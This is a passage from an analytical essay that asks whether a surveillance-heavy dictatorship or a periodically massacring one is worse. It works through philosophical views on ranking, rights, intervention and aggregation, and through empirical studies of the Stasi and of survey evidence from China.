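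The refusal to rank therefore applies only to a range of hard cases in the middle. One person might think control is worse if the massacre kills fewer than 5,000 people, think killing is worse if it kills more than two million, and be unable to rank the regimes if the toll is in between. The invented pair falls within her hard range, but it might not for someone whose range is narrower. Many people would say without hesitation that Amin's Uganda was worse than East Germany in the 1980s, and the small-improvement argument doesn't show that they are wrong.

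Some of the reluctance to rank the two may also come from mistaking irreplaceability for incommensurability, a confusion the philosopher James Griffin pointed out. No amount of freedom can make up to parents for the death of their child, even if the freer society is clearly better overall.

### Choosing without a ranking

People sometimes have to choose between regimes even if neither is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of rational choice allow choosing any option that is no worse than the others. Other theories require the chosen option to be better than the alternatives or equally good, so they can't justify either choice here. Chang's theory permits a choice between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones.

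Suppose an exile leaves a fairly mild controlling regime for a violent one, and later leaves that for a harsher controlling regime. If the violent regime is on a par with both of the others, the permissive theories imply that neither move was a mistake, yet she has ended up somewhere plainly worse than where she started. Broome answers that this isn't irrational if she disowns her first decision when she makes the second. That seems acceptable for one exile, but a foreign government that switched its support between opposition movements in this way would find it harder to explain itself to the people it had abandoned.

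### Wrongs that don't add up

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson questions whether we need to compare such different goods. If the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, she thinks you would ask what you owe your mother and your friend, not which is worth more. We could similarly ask what rulers owe each person they rule.

Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the rival approach of treating violations as quantities and minimizing their total. Nozick thought rights limit what anyone may do, so a person may not violate one right even to prevent several other violations. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, says he shares this view of how rights work, though he disagrees with Nozick about which rights people have.

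On this view, every victim has a complaint of her own. A censored editor's complaint is no weaker because a dictator in a neighboring country has murdered thousands of people. The violent regime's rulers also cannot answer a murdered man's family by saying that they left everyone else alone.

We can blame rulers without ranking their regimes. A court that tries the head of a secret police force needs to know what he did to the people in his files, and evidence about massacres abroad would be irrelevant. We also don't need a ranking to know that the rulers of either country should stop. A dictator can't defend surveillance as an alternative to massacres that he would otherwise order.

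The view allows some comparisons, such as that killing a woman wrongs her far more than reading her letters does. But that compares two wrongs to the same person, whereas ranking the regimes requires weighing the deaths of some people against the surveillance of many others.

Limits on action are much less help to an outsider who has to choose which evil to prevent. Suppose an aid agency can fund only one of two programmes: warning a minority in the violent country before the next massacre, or giving people in the controlling country a safe way to talk to each other. Neither programme violates anyone's rights, so the agency may run either, and to choose between them it has to compare what each would prevent. Few people would accept a coin toss instead if one programme would save a whole town and the other would protect a handful of letters. Chang similarly replies to Anderson that people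 sometimes need comparisons that seem pointless in the abstract. How the agency should count the people on each side is a question about aggregation.

### Rulers who advertise restraint

A critic might accept that the violent regime is worse and still think it unwise to publish that ranking, because the controlling regime's rulers could then point to their low death toll whenever anyone criticized their censorship.

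Sergei Guriev, whose data with Treisman show political killings falling, said on the podcast Democracy Paradox that it was "really good" that the newer dictators have fewer political prisoners and political killings, but that "they are still dictators". These judgements are consistent, because a ruler can be less bad than another and still not be good enough. The hypothetical controlling regime has even less to its credit than the spin dictators Guriev had in mind, who tolerate some criticism.

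Still, a state broadcaster could quote the first half and leave out the second. That is a reason to state them together, but not a strong reason to give up the comparison, because refusing to rank can help dictators too. If critics condemn every dictatorship in the same terms, a ruler gets no credit for telling his troops not to shoot, and one who massacres people can say he is no worse than the rest. The opposite ranking is also open to abuse, as Walzer warned in his reply to Kirkpatrick.

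### Massacre as a reason for war

Deciding when foreign armies may intervene seems to require some sort of ranking. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer allows intervention in response to acts "that shock the moral conscience of mankind". In 1980 he listed massacre, enslavement and the expulsion of very large numbers of people as grounds for intervention, and excluded what he called "ordinary" oppression. One of his main examples was India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which stopped the Pakistani army's massacres there and led to the creation of Bangladesh.

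Walzer bases this threshold on each people's right to work out its own politics and on the limits of what foreigners know, not on a claim that massacre is worse than a lifetime of control. He thinks foreigners know too little about another country to judge how far its people accept their government. They must therefore presume some "fit" between the two, even if the government is a tyranny that its own citizens would be entitled to overthrow. A massacre overturns this presumption, because we can safely assume that the victims condemn it.

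The philosopher David Luban thinks this protects too many governments. According to Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, Luban would allow proportionate war in defence of "socially basic" rights, which people need in order to enjoy any other rights. These include rights against killing, torture and assault, and rights to food, clean water and shelter. Luban also holds that a state whose people don't consent to it has no claim to be left alone. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, he replied to Walzer that the unified nation-state is a myth that glosses over conflict and repression within states.

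Luban's criticism easily leads to the charge that Walzer ranks the two regimes after all. If a massacre justifies a war and lifelong surveillance doesn't, people under surveillance may well conclude that their suffering counts for less. Walzer could answer that war is a good way to stop a massacre but a bad way to end censorship, because a war to end censorship kills people for something other than saving lives. Someone could therefore accept his threshold for war and still think the controlling regime is the worse outcome.

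But Walzer means the threshold to apply even when intervention would kill no one. He imagines an Algeria under a brutally repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into social democrats. Walzer is certain that the Swedes shouldn't use it. He is surely right, but the example doesn't isolate the wrong of intervening, because rewriting a whole population's minds without asking them would itself be an extreme form of total control. A better test would be to imagine that the Swedes could make the secret police's files vanish without changing anyone's beliefs, which seems much easier to justify.

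Walzer's point about what foreigners can know is also weakest when applied to a controlling regime. People whose government reads their letters and prevents every protest can't easily show that they reject it, so their silence looks like acceptance. Another of his critics, Richard Wasserstrom, said it was unrealistic to suppose that a modern state needs its citizens' genuine consent to control them. Walzer replied by citing the revolutions in Nicaragua and Iran, where opposition that outsiders had underestimated or missed brought down the government. But neither government had controlled its people nearly as closely as East Germany's did.

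A severe enough controlling regime might still cross Walzer's threshold, because he counts enslavement. He discusses activists who described Black South Africans under apartheid as slaves in effect, and he thought that if they were right, foreigners could justifiably intervene as they could for legal slaves. A regime that assigned everyone's work and forbade anyone to leave might qualify on the same grounds. But he notes that people often call ordinary oppression slavery, as in the Marxist phrase "wage slavery", and he wants to keep the exception narrow. If every dominated person counted as a slave, as Pettit's comparison with the kindly master might suggest, foreigners could justify invading almost any autocracy.

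Luban's list might do less than Walzer's exception for people whose government watches them but seldom beats or starves them. Walzer notes that Luban wouldn't justify a war for democracy or social justice. So Luban, like Walzer, counts only some forms of oppression as grounds for war, though he includes more violence short of massacre. The dispute over where to draw the line continues in a book by Jordy Rocheleau. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* says the book defends a threshold of mass atrocities, similar to Walzer's, against those who would allow wars for human rights more generally.

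Even the line between massacre and lesser violence is hard to draw. Mueller points out that Walzer, following John Stuart Mill, doesn't think a people who fail to free themselves have a right to foreign protection, even against "a bloody repression". Iran's crackdown in January 2026 put down a popular movement, but many people would also call it a massacre.

The threshold also applies to what a government is doing now, not to what kind of government it is. In a preface to the 2006 edition of his book, Walzer wrote that a regime capable of mass murder but not engaged in it is not liable to military attack. He therefore opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though Saddam Hussein had massacred Iraqis. The invented violent regime carries out a massacre only once every twenty years on average, so in most years foreigners couldn't justify invading either country. But Walzer would allow embargoes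 and no-fly zones against a brutal regime whose past massacres give reason to expect another.

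## Weighing some deaths against many unfree lives

Anyone who can help only one of the two countries has to compare a small number of very great losses with a huge number of smaller ones. The simplest way is to convert both into life-years (one year of one person's life) and add them up. By this measure, the controlling regime in the invented pair is worse unless life under it is hardly any worse than life under the violent one. But the result depends on aggregation, which is adding up harms to different people and comparing the totals. Some philosophers reject aggregation entirely, and others accept it only within limits.

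### Adding up life-years

All the inputs below are assumptions. Each country has 50 million people, and everyone the state kills would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

| | Controlling regime | Violent regime |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year (assumed) | 20 | 5,000 on average |
| Life-years lost per death (assumed) | 40 | 40 |
| Life-years lost to killing, per year | 800 | 200,000 |
| Average duration (assumed) | 200 years | 20 years |
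| Life-years lost to killing, in total | 160,000 | 4 million |

Each year, the violent regime's killings take 199,200 more years of life than the controlling regime's. Spread over 50 million people, that is 0.4 percent of a year each, or about a day and a half. So if control makes an average year more than 0.4 percent worse than a year under the violent regime, control is worse by simple addition.

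Here, "10 percent worse" means that a person would value ten years of the worse life the same as nine of the better one. If control makes every year 10 percent worse, the loss is equivalent to 5 million life-years annually. To match that, the violent regime would have to kill about 125,000 people a year, or 2.5 million (one resident in twenty) in each massacre. Only evidence about life under such regimes can show whether 10 percent is realistic. The assumption that each victim loses 40 years of life matters much less. If all the victims were children with 70 years ahead of them, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

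Duration makes the controlling regime look worse still. Assume that a free government follows each regime, that the population stays the same, and that a survivor's year under either regime is worse than a free year by the same fraction. People under the controlling regime bear that loss for 180 more years. Its total harm is greater if the fraction exceeds about 0.04 percent, which is less than four hours a year.

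The two fractions needn't be equal. If life under the violent regime is 10 percent worse than a free life, the controlling regime still does more total harm once life under it is a little over 1 percent worse than a free life. This depends heavily on the controlling regime lasting ten times as long, which may not be realistic, and on freedom following the violent regime. If another violent regime replaces each one that falls, for the same two centuries, the violent side no longer has the advantage of a shorter duration, and the threshold returns to a difference of 0.4 percentage points between the two fractions.

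### Worse for whom?

A day and a half from each of 50 million people adds up to about 200,000 life-years, but no single person loses that much. Taurek (1977) argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* that this is a reason not to add up different people's losses. He imagines having a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and says he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

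If we told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each outcome is worse for whoever dies in it, and no one suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Similarly, Taurek says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

Taurek's position doesn't rank the two regimes as outcomes, so it doesn't support the view that killing is worse. A murdered man loses far more than someone whose letters the police read, but Taurek says he isn't arguing that we must spare whoever stands to lose most. The controlling regime also murders people, though only twenty a year, and he wouldn't call 5,000 murders a worse thing in itself than twenty. His position is very hard to accept, because it implies that a stranger who could prevent either a massacre or a single murder might as well toss a coin.

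Taurek softens this for public officials. A coastguard captain choosing between many people at one end of a volcanic island and a few at the other should probably head for the many. He explains this without adding up losses. If the islanders all paid for the ship, and none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, each would have agreed to a policy of saving the larger number because it gave them the best chance of rescue.

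Taurek argues in part that because a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a third party may save the arm too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, asks whether some difference between the man and us could mean that we, but not he, ought to save the life. One obvious difference is that the arm is his. We let people give extra weight to their own interests, but an outsider with nothing at stake has no similar excuse. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, rejects Taurek's claim that we must think only about losses to people and never about the loss of people. He argues that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

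### The transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an example in which refusing to add is more attractive. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes it. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, and his injury won't get worse if he waits until the match ends.

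Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, but can't add everyone else's disappointment to her own. Bertram doubted that most people would share the conviction that we should act right away.

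Scanlon may be right about Jones, but the example works because each viewer loses so little. A woman whom the state bars from her profession and forbids to travel has a serious complaint of her own, independent of anyone else's. Scanlon recognized that his theory had trouble with cases in between. In *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, Zhang (2024) quotes his later remark that he finished the book "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

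### From deaths to headaches

At the other extreme, Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up harms without any limit. He argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should accept that killing an innocent person would be permissible if it prevented enough mild headaches. Few people find this plausible at first. He reasons that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which together are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to headaches. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than some vast number of headaches.

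The same chain could run from murder through life imprisonment and the loss of a career to opened letters. Someone who thinks that no number of opened letters could be as bad as a murder has to reject part of this argument. They could say that some harm is so bad that no number of slightly lesser harms outweighs it. But if death is such a harm, it would be worse for one person to die than for everyone else in the universe to suffer severe mutilation. They could instead deny that if A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A must be less bad than C. But then each of three options might be worse than one of the others, which would leave no best choice. Norcross finds both replies harder to believe than his conclusion.

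Like Steinhoff, Norcross points to the roads, where most of us already accept deaths for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet few people think the country is obliged to introduce one. He rejects every difference he considers between accepting these deaths and killing to prevent headaches. Consent doesn't separate the two cases, he argues, because many victims of fast traffic never agreed to the risk, including children and people who die from breathing polluted air. He also considers the reply that killing is worse than letting people die. It may be ten or a hundred times worse, he says, but a proportionately larger benefit could still justify it.

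*Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) contains a similar argument from risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Norcross thinks it's also better for them to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day, so one death is better than five million such headaches.

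Like Steinhoff's injection, these examples are most convincing when nearly everyone shares the risk and the benefit. That isn't the case when soldiers massacre a minority. The examples are good evidence that small risks of death are sometimes worth taking, but weaker evidence that benefits to some people can outweigh the murder of others.

Another reason to count small losses is that they add up when a choice is repeated. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) quotes Derek Parfit on the view that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. Parfit imagines a community of just over a million people. If they made this choice once for each member, everyone would gain a year but lose a million minutes, or nearly two years.

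The violent regime's killings also recur. Suppose people accept a form of control that makes every year 1 percent worse to avoid an average of 5,000 deaths a year. After forty years, each resident has lost the equivalent of 0.4 years of life to avoid a risk that would have taken 0.16 years on average. In Parfit's community, everyone gets a turn at receiving the extra year, so everyone ends up worse off. But in the violent country, about one person in 250 would be killed over those forty years, and that person would have been much better off under control.

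### Losses large enough to count

Limited aggregation is the view that smaller harms may together outweigh a great one only if each is serious enough in comparison with it. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) defends a version he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He thinks a health service should prevent paraplegia in a large enough number of people rather than save one young adult's life, but that no number of mild headaches could take priority over that life.

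On Voorhoeve's view, a loss counts if someone who gives his own interests as much weight as morality allows could permissibly save himself from it rather than save a stranger's life. We may then add that loss to other people's. For example, a man may spend his own money to avoid paraplegia rather than cure a stranger's fatal illness, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

Many people seem to agree with him about the two cases. In an online survey he cites, 64 percent of 532 respondents gave his pair of answers, although most were philosophers or philosophy students. In Oregon in 1990, officials recommended ranking tooth capping above treatment for fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. But intuitions about such choices are unsteady. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* reports that 44 percent of a representative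 British sample didn't always put the more severe burden first, even when the groups were the same size.

The loss from living under control is probably serious enough to count on Voorhoeve's test. With a 10 percent loss, a woman with 40 years ahead of her loses the equivalent of 4 years, while a woman of the same age whom soldiers kill loses all 40. Few people think anyone must give up four years of her life to save a stranger, though we would admire her if she did. If the loss does count, limited aggregation also ranks control as worse, because 50 million such losses add up to about 25 times the loss from the killings.

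That isn't true of losses near the thresholds from simple addition. At 0.4 percent, the same woman loses the equivalent of 58 days over forty years, and at 0.04 percent about six days. Letting a stranger die to avoid losing six days would be wrong, so a loss that small doesn't count, no matter how many people suffer it. It's unclear where between six days and four years a loss starts to count. People disagree about how much they can be morally required to sacrifice, and Taurek, for one, didn't think anyone else should have to give up an arm to save his life.

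The test also depends on comparing whole lives. The murdered woman loses 40 years, so the other woman's loss should also be counted over all the years she lives under control. A 10 percent loss comes to about five weeks in a single year, which might seem too little to weigh against a death, but someone who lived to eighty under control from birth would lose the equivalent of eight years.

An average can also obscure the fact that control harms some people much more than others. Suppose control hardly affects most residents but halves the worth of every year for 400,000 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, by barring them from their work and banishing them to remote towns. Over 40 years, each of them loses the equivalent of 20 years of life, which is surely a large enough loss to weigh against a death. Together they lose about as many life-years annually as the violent regime's victims.

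Critics object that limited aggregation lets an option nobody will take affect the choice between two others. In one example, a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and a finger is too small a loss to count against a death. If we can prevent either the paraplegia or the loss of the fingers, but not both, we should save the fingers. If saving a dying man is a third option, the fingers no longer count and we should prevent the paraplegia, even though the man dies in both cases.

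Voorhoeve replies that promises work like this. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead and explain this to your friend. So it matters whether the friend has asked to come, even if he won't get the room.

This seems a good reply about how to choose. But it would be odd if our ability to prevent a murder in a third country affected which of two countries' regimes was the worse outcome. Limited aggregation is therefore better suited to deciding which regime to resist first than to judging which is the worse outcome. Voorhoeve also restricts his argument to harms that nobody inflicts, such as illness, whereas rulers inflict both massacres and surveillance.

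Patrick Tomlin also criticises the view, arguing in *On Limited Aggregation* that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Mann defends it against him in *The relevance view* and develops the defence further in a 2026 thesis.

### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a loss matters more when it leaves someone very badly off. Prioritarians give such losses extra weight, though not infinite weight. A Dutch advisory council combined this idea with limited aggregation. According to Voorhoeve's *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, the council proposed spending no public money on minor burdens and ranking the rest by cost-effectiveness, with more weight given to severe burdens.

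Someone who dies young in a massacre is usually much worse off, over her whole life, than someone who lives to old age under surveillance. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours the controlling regime, but the weight has to be large to change the ranking. If control makes each year 1 percent worse, a life-year lost to killing would have to count 2.5 times as much as one lost to control, and if control makes each year 10 percent worse, 25 times as much. Over the regimes' whole duration, if both make a survivor's year 10 percent worse than a free one, it would have to count more than 230 times as much. Some of the extra weight would also go to the people control hurts most, such as long-term prisoners, because they are badly off too.

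The maximin principle gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Both regimes kill people, so the worst-off person in each could be about equally badly off. The usual way to break such a tie is to compare the next worst-off person in each, and so on. The violent regime has thousands more murder victims, so it comes out worse however much control harms everyone else. This could change if the controlling regime kept many people in conditions worse than an early death.

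The table shows which regime each view ranks as worse, using the yearly figures.

| View | If control makes a year 0.5% worse | If control makes a year 10% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Controlling | Controlling |
| Life-years lost to killing count five times | Violent | Controlling |
| Limited aggregation | Probably violent | Probably controlling |
| Absolute priority for the worst off | Violent | Violent |
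| Taurek's refusal to add | No ranking | No ranking |

So at 10 percent, the ranking reverses only if we give the people who lose most absolute priority or a weight above 25, or if we have a reason to think that a loss of four years is too small to count.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes what the dead lose but not how their deaths affect others. Suppose each killing leaves ten relatives and friends whose next twenty years are 20 percent worse. That adds another 40 life-years per death and raises the threshold for control from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. If fear of the next massacre also makes an average year under the violent regime 1 percent worse, the added loss is 500,000 life-years annually, more than twice the loss from the killings. The harm to survivors may therefore be a stronger argument than the number of dead for thinking the violent regime is worse.

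Simple addition also gives the same total whoever the victims are. If they all come from a minority of one million, each member loses an average of 20 percent of a year of life annually to the killings, and the other 49 million people lose nothing. A member of the minority would then be better off under the controlling regime unless it made her years more than 20 percent worse. For everyone else, almost any loss from control would make the violent regime better. Norcross sees no moral difference between a law to execute two people chosen by lot after it passes and one that names two people chosen by lot beforehand. But in his example everyone had the same chance of being chosen, which isn't true when the victims come from a persecuted minority.

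In Taurek's island example, if most people always live in the north and a few in the south, a policy of sending the rescue ship to the larger group does not give everyone an equal chance. The southerners can't see the policy as showing equal concern for them, and Taurek thinks it would be less hypocritical to force it on them than to lecture them about the greater good.

Finally, the calculation rests on the assumption that unfreedom makes people's lives worse. Some people may live under control without feeling any worse, like a slave who is content with a kindly master. If that were true of everyone, no life-years would be lost to control, and the violent regime would be worse by 0.4 percent of a year per person. Pettit would still say that the controlling regime's subjects had lost their freedom. We could add a separate figure for that loss, but it would depend on a judgement about how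 much freedom matters, which no survey of how people feel could confirm.

Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding serious harm has priority because of the value of autonomy, not well-being. Serious injuries, he says, interfere with a wide range of things people want to do. By that standard, death is the greatest loss because it prevents everything a person might still have done. But a state that decides where people work and what they may read also prevents much of what they might have done, even if they are content.

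## What control without killing costs the people under it

If we simply add up the harms, the controlling regime in the invented pair is worse than the violent one if control makes an average year more than 0.4 percent worse. Evidence can only partly settle whether it does, because domination may be a wrong even if it has no effects, and researchers can only measure effects. The best evidence comes from East Germany, because much of the Stasi's archive survived and a West German household survey began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, a few months before reunification.

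### Informers and trust

The Stasi's informers, about 142,000 in the 1980s, kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some counties had more than eight times as many informers per resident as others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) used these differences to estimate how surveillance affected people after the regime had gone.

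The Stasi may have sent more informers to counties that already differed from the rest, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany had 15 districts, each made up of many counties. Berlin set almost all policy, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. The neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws and similar economies, but often different numbers of informers. As a further safeguard, the researchers used only the part of a county's informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district. They assigned each person to the county where that person had lived before the Wall opened, and followed people until 2010 even if they moved.

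The average county had 3.8 active informers per 1,000 residents. The table gives the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation increase, about 1.4 more informers per 1,000.

| Outcome after 1990 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower (about 5 percent) |
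| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher (about five days a year) |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

Several checks support these estimates. The paired counties had not differed systematically in turnout, unemployment or votes for extremist parties before the Second World War. Accounting for political arrests hardly changed the results, so the damage seems to come from the surveillance itself rather than from imprisonment. Turnout was already lower in 1990, two years before people could read their Stasi files, which suggests they had learned distrust under the regime rather than from the files.

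The result for trust is still less secure than it looks. Across all counties, people in the more heavily watched ones trusted strangers slightly more. The relation turns negative only when neighboring counties are compared across a district border. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi put more informers where people were more trusting and the economy was stronger. That may be right, but the finding then depends entirely on the border comparison. D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, also used district borders and the same household survey, but looked only at heads of households. They found no relation between surveillance and either trust or education.

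They found lasting conformity instead. Decades later, people from heavily watched counties believed more strongly that others controlled their lives, held more mainstream political views and were less likely to say that they were gay. For each standard deviation increase in surveillance, they were also a third more likely to put savings into fixed-interest products, almost the only kind available in East Germany. Both teams found that surveillance had effects long after it stopped, though they disagree about which ones. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they used the same surveys and the same counts of informers.

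Lichter and colleagues extended their result to an East Germany with no informers and estimated that incomes there would have been about 17 percent higher, enough to explain up to half of the pay gap between East and West. The estimate assumes that each additional informer did the same amount of harm, however many there were. Coauthor Siegloch is more cautious in *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a press release from his research institute, ZEW, saying that the Stasi alone can't be responsible for the differences between East and West.

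The study also can't detect the effects of censorship and the travel ban, because it compares counties and both applied in all of them. A 17 percent loss of income doesn't mean that a life is 17 percent worse. The most useful result for comparing regimes may be that the losses outlasted the regime. The life-year calculation included only the years before each regime fell, but the economic effects were still present in the late 2000s, though weaker for people born after 1973. Massacres have long-lasting effects too, so including later losses doesn't necessarily favour the violent regime.

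The number of political prisoners is also a poor guide to how much people suffered. *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2022) found that between 1984 and 1988, East German counties had fewer political imprisonments where the Stasi had more spies for each person it was monitoring. Steinert's explanation is that officers with better information made fewer mistaken arrests, and that they also replaced arrests with what the Stasi called decomposition, secret harassment meant to wreck a person's reputation, friendships or career. Someone whose colleagues stopped speaking to her because of a rumour the Stasi planted might never learn why, and she would not appear in any count of people imprisoned or killed.

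### Life satisfaction before and after reunification

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Easterlin and Plagnol (2008), in *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany*, report that East Germans' answers averaged 6.59 on a scale from 0 to 10 in June 1990. The average fell by more than half a point over the next year and recovered to 6.51 by 1999. On this measure, East Germans were about as satisfied after nine years in a united democratic Germany as they had been in June 1990.

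The 6.59 doesn't describe life under the dictatorship, because by June 1990 the Wall had been open for seven months and East Germans had voted in a free election. It therefore doesn't show that freedom was worth nothing to them. A later comparison by Easterlin has the same problem. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Easterlin (2014a)* lists 6.57 under socialism and 6.55 under capitalism, but the data begin in 1990.

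Income changed at the same time as freedom. East German output in 1991 was 68 percent of its 1989 level, and unemployment, which had officially not existed, rose to around 11 percent. Easterlin and Plagnol conclude that the economic collapse outweighed whatever effect political change had. East Germans' satisfaction also differed by area of life. In 1990 they rated the availability of goods and the state of the environment only slightly above 3, but childcare and work above 7. By 1999 their ratings of goods and the environment had risen, while those of childcare and work had fallen.

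Surveys from before 1989 don't solve the problem. The share of people satisfied with their lives fell from 71 percent in 1981 to 56 percent in 1990 in Hungary, and from 76 percent in 1981 to 25 percent in 1995 in Tambov, a region of Russia. But Hungary was entering a slump by 1990, Russia's economy had shrunk badly by 1995, and the people surveyed in 1981 had reason to be careful about what they said.

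A comparison with West Germany is a little more informative. In June 1990 East Germans were about 0.7 points less satisfied than West Germans, or roughly 10 percent. If the scale measured how much a year of life is worth, which is a big assumption, that would be far more than 0.4 percent. But the gap was still about 0.5 points in 1999, long after the Stasi was gone, and it had narrowed only because West Germans had become less satisfied. Most of the gap must have had other causes, most obviously lower income.

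The surveys are also too coarse to detect the smallest losses that could matter. On the same assumption, a loss of 0.4 percent of a year is about 0.03 points on the scale. Even if a survey showed no difference between free and unfree people, the true loss could still be large enough to make the controlling regime worse when everyone's losses are added up.

### Leaving

People's actions may be better evidence than their answers. According to Lichter and colleagues, about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. For most of that time they could take a train to East Berlin and walk into the western half of the city. They gave up their homes and usually most of their property, so they must have expected to gain a lot by leaving.

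After the Wall went up in August 1961, leaving without permission could be fatal. According to the city of Berlin's *Victims of the Wall*, well over 100,000 people tried to escape across the Wall or the inner-German border by 1988, and more than 600 of them were shot or died in other ways. *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* (Hertle and Nooke, 2011) counts at least 140 deaths at the Berlin Wall alone. Earlier counts were as low as 78, partly because investigators used different sources. The 140 include 101 people who were trying to escape, along with bystanders and border guards. In addition, at least 251 travellers died before, during or after border checks in Berlin, according to Chronik der Mauer's *Victims at the wall*.

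By these figures, about six in every 1,000 people who tried to escape died. Someone who accepts a 0.6 percent chance of dying in the attempt gives up, on average, 0.6 percent of her remaining life. If she knew the odds, getting out must have been worth at least that much to her. It was probably worth a good deal more, because many attempts failed and the courts sent tens of thousands of people to prison for trying.

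However, most escapers were going to West Germany, which gave them citizenship and much higher pay as well as freedom. Hundreds of thousands of East Germans moved west in 1990 and 1991, when the dictatorship was over and the main difference left was economic. Fewer than one East German in a hundred risked their lives at the border, and those who did were presumably among the people who most wanted to leave. Their choices show that some people would risk death to leave a regime that killed few people, but not how much the average resident would have risked.

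Staying doesn't show that the other 99 percent were content. A father might have stayed because he couldn't take small children through a minefield, or because his parents were ill. The Stasi also punished the relatives of people who opposed the regime, so an escaper's sister could lose her career. Few people could leave legally, and only about 0.1 percent of the population emigrated each year between 1962 and 1988. Migration after the border controls ended doesn't show what everyone had wanted either. D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from heavily watched counties were less likely to move west after 1989, which is hard to explain if the most oppressed were the keenest to go.

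### What people tell interviewers

Many people who live under surveillance say they approve of it. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit, a set of public and commercial schemes that rate the trustworthiness of people and companies. These schemes can, for example, stop someone who ignores a court debt from buying plane tickets. In her results, published in 2019, 80 percent approved and 1 percent disapproved. Approval was strongest among richer, better-educated people in cities. *State surveillance in the digital age* (2024), a study of attitudes to such systems, notes that little comparable research exists outside China, and that support for the systems tends to go with a general sense of fear. Someone who is afraid of fraud or crime may sincerely want the state to watch her neighbours.

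A person who fears the authorities has a reason to tell an interviewer that she approves of them, and better surveillance gives her a stronger one. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no respondent has had to say whether she does.

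Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments in China and reported in 2019 that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 percent of their respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked openly, while the estimates from list experiments were between 50 and 70 percent. They treat the lower figures as an upper limit on real support, because some people may not trust even an anonymous list.

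The method can also err in the other direction. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who used it to study Vladimir Putin's popularity, later warned that list experiments can make leaders seem less popular than they are, because some people undercount when a list gets longer. So the true gap in China may be smaller than 25 points. Even with a 25-point gap, at least half of the respondents seem to support the party sincerely, so concealment can't explain all the approval.

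Ignorance may also explain some of the support for social credit. In an experiment, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some Chinese students that the state could use the system to punish political dissent, and those students' support fell significantly. Telling students that it helped to keep order didn't raise support, perhaps because state media had already told them so. The students' approval was sincere, but it had depended on what the censors let them know.

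Questions about a person's own life may be safer to answer honestly than questions about the government. Easterlin and Plagnol point out that East European newspapers under Communism received plenty of letters complaining about daily life. East Germans also gave the shops and the environment very low ratings, which suggests they weren't just being polite. But those ratings again come from June 1990, when the Stasi no longer existed. If a controlling regime blamed people for ungrateful attitudes, even "How satisfied are you with your life?" could be a dangerous question.

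### Contentment learned under constraint

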